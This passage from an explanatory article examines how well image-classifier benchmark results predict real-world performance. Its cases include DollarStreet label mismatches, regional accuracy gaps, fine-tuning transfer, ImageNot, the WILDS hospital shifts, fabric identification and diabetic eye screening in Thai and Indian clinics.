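Part of the difference probably comes from the labels. An ImageNet network can answer only with ImageNet's class names, so the researchers used a table that translates DollarStreet's classes into ImageNet's. Many of the matches are loose. The only answer counted as correct for "salt" is "salt shaker", even when the photo shows a bag of salt. Similarly, "toys" is matched only to "toyshop", "medication" to "medicine cabinet", and "home" to "manufactured home".

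Loose matches also flatten the slope. Suppose only 40 of every 100 pictures show something that fits the translated class. If a network improves from recognising 50% of objects to 90%, its test score rises from 20% to 36%, a gain of 16 points instead of 40. ObjectNet also consists of photographs taken in people's homes, but its makers identified the classes that actually overlap with ImageNet's, and its slope is close to those of the other standard sets.

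An experiment by Richards and colleagues supports this explanation, although they ran it for another purpose. They retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer on DollarStreet's training images, which raised its DollarStreet score from 23.5% to 76.8%. The earlier layers had not changed, so they must already have been extracting most of the information needed to tell the objects apart. Some of the 53-point gain may come from learning what objects look like in other countries, but much of it probably comes from learning how labels such as "salt" are used in DollarStreet. The retraining also raised the network's score on GeoDE from 65.4% to 77.0%, although it included no GeoDE pictures.

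The differences between regions are harder to dismiss. Richards and colleagues measured the gap between a model's best region, Europe, and its worst, Africa. ResNets had an average gap of 14.5 points on DollarStreet and 5.0 on GeoDE. The best CLIP model had gaps of 17.0 and 6.5 points. The translation table can't have caused its DollarStreet gap, because the model used DollarStreet's own class names.

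On DollarStreet, the gap between accuracy on European and African pictures more than tripled from the weakest models to the best, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast on European pictures. The tripling overstates the change, since a model that recognises almost nothing can't have a large gap. For example, if a weak model scores 10% on European pictures and 5% on African ones, and a strong model scores 37% and 20%, the gap grows from 5 points to 17, but the African score stays at about half the European one. Still, the strong model fails on 17 more of every 100 African pictures than European ones, which a single average would hide. On GeoDE, the gap neither grew nor shrank consistently as models improved.

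Only one of five training methods designed to improve robustness or accuracy, AugMix, narrowed the gap on both datasets, and only by 1.9 points on GeoDE and 0.9 on DollarStreet. Larger models and larger training sets didn't narrow it. Retraining the last layer on DollarStreet reduced the gap from 17.1 points to 5.5 on DollarStreet and from 4.9 to 1.6 on GeoDE. This is encouraging for anyone who can collect training pictures where the model will be used.

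### Fine-tuning on practical datasets

A company that wants to sort pictures of diseased leaves usually takes a network trained on ImageNet and trains it further on its own labelled pictures. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) examined whether a better ImageNet model is a better starting point. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six datasets that experts had collected for practical purposes, and tuned the training settings separately for each network.

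Across all 19 networks, those that scored higher on ImageNet mostly scored higher on the practical tasks too. Much of that trend came from the oldest and smallest networks. The table covers only networks above 70% on ImageNet, with every task's score converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per ten points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | Identify the animal in a wildlife photograph | 0.17 | 1.1 |
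| APTOS 2019 | Grade diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Human Protein Atlas | Locate proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Detect skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Tell healthy leaves from four diseases | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

The low correlations alone are weak evidence, because any correlation shrinks when the models cover a narrow range. The small gains are more informative, though they don't all have the same cause. On EuroSAT there was almost no room to improve, since every network above 60% on ImageNet already scored more than 98.5%.

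Scores on the eye disease dataset had plenty of room to improve, and better training methods for the task raised them more than a better ImageNet network did. The dataset is scored with kappa, which measures agreement with clinicians and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt raised their networks' scores by at least 0.03 with larger images, extra training data and stronger augmentation. After these changes, a ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, scored 0.890. The winner of the public competition reached 0.936.

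How similar a task's images looked to ImageNet did not predict whether the task would benefit. The cassava images are ordinary photographs of plants, and the protein slides look nothing like ImageNet, yet the protein task benefited more. The winning entry in the cassava competition combined several networks, including an EfficientNet that scored 89.5% on its own and a much smaller MobileNet that scored 89.4%.

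On four of the six practical tasks, a network's average score on the other five datasets predicted its rank better than ImageNet accuracy did. The source of the training images also mattered. A large CLIP model beat all 19 networks on four of the six datasets, so advances in web-scale training did improve performance on some practical tasks, although advances in network design mostly had not. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers trained CLIP's last layer before training the whole network and did not do this with the other 19.

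ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet test a model, without further training, on new pictures of classes it was already trained on. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt instead trained their networks on new classes and tested them on images from the same source as the new training data. For the wildlife task, they used only camera locations that were also in the training set. Because the two kinds of test measure different things, ImageNet accuracy could be a poor guide to which network will do best on wildlife photographs even if accuracy on familiar cameras is a fair guide to accuracy on new ones, as it roughly was in Miller and colleagues' experiments.

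### ImageNot

Rankings can also hold on very different data. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but differs in nearly every other way. It has 1,000 classes, none of them in ImageNet, with 1,000 training pictures each, and nobody checked the labels. A program picked the pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned web images, by comparing each caption with the dictionary definition of a class. The two datasets are so different that a network could classify pictures by which one they came from with 97% accuracy.

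They then trained nine well-known network designs, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on ImageNot. They set the same tuning budget for every design in advance, so that no one could keep adjusting a design that ranked lower than expected until it moved up.

The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNot, ranging from about 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%. But relative progress was nearly identical, since the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. When each design's accuracy relative to AlexNet was plotted for one dataset against the other, the fitted line had a slope of 1.01 and the correlation was 0.99. In percentage points, progress was smaller on ImageNot (20 points instead of 28), so whether progress carried over in full depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or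 in percentage points.

This is strong evidence that architectures developed on ImageNet are good at more than ImageNet. It is weaker evidence that ImageNet scores help in choosing a model for a given job, for two reasons. First, Salaudeen and Hardt compared architectures by training each from scratch on a million images of the new kind, which few companies have. Second, they picked nine landmark architectures that differ widely in quality, which makes them easy to rank. When they trained the same architectures on the much smaller CIFAR-10, the margins of error for most of the best ones overlapped.

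*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) covers the harder case of more similar designs. It tests 500 convolutional networks, which all need nearly the same amount of computation, on varied image collections, including coral reef pictures. According to Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt's summary, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on these collections poorly when the networks were trained from scratch, and better when they started from ImageNet-trained weights.

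The two results are compatible because ImageNet scores can reliably show that a 2022 design is better than AlexNet for almost any kind of picture, yet be little help in choosing between two designs of the same size and generation. *LOVM* (2023) notes that, for models that match images with text, a ranking by ImageNet score is the same for every task, so it can't reflect that different models do best on different datasets.

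### What changes outside the test set

The five ImageNet test sets change what the pictures look like but keep much else the same. For the most part, a person still judged each picture to be a recognisable example of its class. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by selecting web pictures by caption alone, and ImageNet-trained models did significantly worse on the result. They argue that people who choose pictures by eye favour stereotypical ones, whereas selecting by caption filters less on visual details because a caption leaves most of them out. A classifier in use also gets pictures that nobody has chosen as recognisable examples, since it receives whatever its users photograph.

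The test sets also leave out changes in objects over time, partly because ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A were designed to avoid them. But a company that installs a classifier in 2026 will need it to recognize products released in 2028.

New equipment can affect accuracy even more. WILDS (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021) is a collection of datasets whose training and test data come from different hospitals, cameras, regions or years. In its baseline experiments on tumour slides, a network's accuracy fell from 93.2% at the hospitals it had trained on to 70.3% at a new one. Models that do equally well at the old hospitals can differ widely at the new one, so a hospital has to test a model on its own slides to know what accuracy to expect.

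*From Benchmark to Deployment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained to identify a fabric's construction (jersey, twill, satin and so on) from photographs of swatches, which sourcing companies now mostly sort by hand. Accuracy was 91% at first, but about 29% of the test images turned out to be exact copies of training images. Without the copies, the best network scored 85.5% on a random sample. It scored 58.0% on pictures from archives it hadn't trained on, which often included a ruler and were framed differently. The last two figures cover different sets of fabrics, which may explain some of the gap.

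The network's confidence also became a poorer guide to which of its answers were wrong. For 95% of the automatically accepted answers to be right, the company could accept only 1.6% of the archive swatches and would have to check the rest by hand. Varying the scale and framing of the training pictures, and averaging the network's answers over three central crops of each test picture, raised accuracy to 72.8% and the share the company could accept to 32.7%. A zero-shot CLIP model scored only 13.5% on the fabrics, compared with about 7% for guessing among the 14 types, so CLIP's good results on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R evidently don't carry over to identifying types of fabric.

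In all these cases the pictures look different, but the correct answer for a given input can also change, which is called concept shift. It is common in tabular data, which consists of records with columns such as age, occupation and income. Two people with the same age, job and working hours may earn different amounts in different places, so a model that learned the relation in one place will be wrong in the other, however well it handles unfamiliar inputs. Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong, who built the WhyShift benchmark in 2023, studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in this relation were the most common kind. On TableShift, a collection of 15 tabular tasks from the same year, accuracy on shifted data nevertheless rose roughly linearly with accuracy on the original data, and accuracy fell more where the class frequencies had changed more.

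The ImageNet test sets can't measure how well a model performs under concept shift, because their makers tried to keep the meaning of each label fixed. That simplification is reasonable for photographs of teapots but riskier for medical images, where two hospitals may use different criteria to separate "healthy" from "diseased".

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A screening programme in Thailand shows that even a well-matched test can miss problems that arise in use. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, and doctors can detect the damage in a photograph of the back of the eye. Thailand has few retinal specialists, so nurses take the photographs and send them away for review. They typically emailed normal-looking ones in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for the results. Google developed a classifier that could give a result while the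 patient was still in the clinic.

The classifier had already done well on Thai patients in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), which tested it on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. This test was much closer to the intended use than ImageNet-V2 is to a phone app, but it included only images clear enough to grade.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then observed the system and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. They found that busy, poorly equipped clinics struggled to produce images of the quality the system required. The system was designed to reject unclear photographs rather than make unreliable predictions from them. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and MIT Technology Review reported in April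 2020 that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

An accuracy figure for gradable images leaves these patients out. If the system rejects 21% of patients' images and grades 95% of the rest correctly, only 75% of patients get a correct result during their visit. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those without a car or time off work. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected images, and were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in them. Uploading each image over a slow internet connection caused further delays. One nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours.

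The accuracy figure may still have been right. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics where the system gave its results on the spot. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. It detected 91.4% of cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked every image as a safety measure, and correctly cleared 95.4% of patients without such disease, almost the same as the specialists. Google helped to fund the study.

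The system therefore performed about as well in the clinics as would be expected from results on a good test set, but those results gave no indication of the rejected photographs, extra journeys and slow uploads. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, notes that the larger study suggested but did not prove one expected benefit, that immediate results make patients more likely to follow up on a referral. This benefit depends on how people respond to the system, which labelled photographs cannot measure.

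The Thai results can also show the effect of changed class frequencies. Suppose two regions of 1,000 patients each use the system, and in both it detects 91.4% of cases and clears 95.4% of healthy patients.

| Patients with the disease | Patients the system flags | Flagged patients who have the disease | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 133 | 69% | 95.0% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 63 | 29% | 95.3% |

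Accuracy hardly changes, but most flagged patients in the second region are healthy. A clinic there would therefore send many people on unnecessary journeys. ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch all have roughly equal numbers of pictures in each class, so scores on them don't reveal this problem.

A later study from India suggests that continuing to check a system after it is in use can catch such problems. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, drew a random sample of 4,537 patients from the more than 600,000 whom a Google system had screened. The system detected 97.0% of the severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. It had graded all the severe cases it missed as moderate, not healthy. The researchers, several of whom worked for Google, recommend that developers monitor every such system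 after deployment and publish the results.

### Choosing a benchmark by similarity

Benchmarks can disagree about which training method is best, which makes it hard to choose one before a field trial. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods, most of which aim to stop models from relying on spurious features. The best method on Waterbirds, which artificially combines birds and backgrounds, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Results on the WILDS datasets disagreed in a similar way. Averaging across all the benchmarks hides the disagreement and does not show which result applies to a given problem.

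Bell and colleagues advise choosing the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. Their measure of similarity is how much a spurious feature hurts an ordinary model:

1. Divide the data into groups, such as water birds on land and water birds on water.
2. Train one network in the ordinary way, and another that gives more weight to examples from small groups, so that relying on the spurious feature no longer pays off.
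3. Find the group on which the ordinary network does worst, and compute how probable each network considers the correct labels there.
4. Take the logarithm of the second network's probability divided by the first's. Call the result K.

A high K means that the spurious feature accounts for much of the task's difficulty. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32 and NICO++ a K of −0.47, which may be why different methods do best on them. The last step is to choose the method that did best on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data.

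Bell and colleagues first discard benchmarks that fail basic checks. A benchmark should make ordinary training fail for some groups, give different methods different scores, and agree most with others with a similar K. One set of ImageNet pictures, meant for studying backgrounds, failed all three.

They tested their advice by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new problem. The table shows some of the results, measured as accuracy on the group where the chosen method did worst. The means are calculated from the paper's figures for all eight datasets.

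| New problem | Best method on average, all benchmarks | Best method on average, sound benchmarks only | Best method on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| DollarStreet | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| Mean of all eight | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

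Choosing the closest benchmark gave the best result, or tied for it, in five of the eight cases. But most of the gains were small, and the loss on MetaShift was large enough that averaging over the sound benchmarks did slightly better overall. The advice is sensible in principle, but this is weak evidence for it. K also measures only one kind of similarity. DollarStreet has a low K, which suggests that spurious features are not its main difficulty, so a method for suppressing them may not suit it, whichever benchmark is used to choose the method.

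When no benchmark is close enough, simulating the expected change may help. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares simulated changes of scanner and patient group with real ones in medical images. When several changes occurred together, the simulated and real changes in performance had a correlation of 0.95. When only the patient group changed, the simulation correctly predicted in 83% of cases whether performance would rise or fall. These tests cover only the changes that someone thought to simulate.

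The most direct evidence comes from labelling a random sample of the images the model will receive in use. With 400 images and an accuracy of about 80%, the margin of error is four percentage points either way. That is too wide to tell apart two similar models, but narrow enough to detect a drop like the one from 85.5% to 58.0% on the fabric swatches. The sample has to include blurred and badly lit pictures, because the Thai clinics had to deal with those too.
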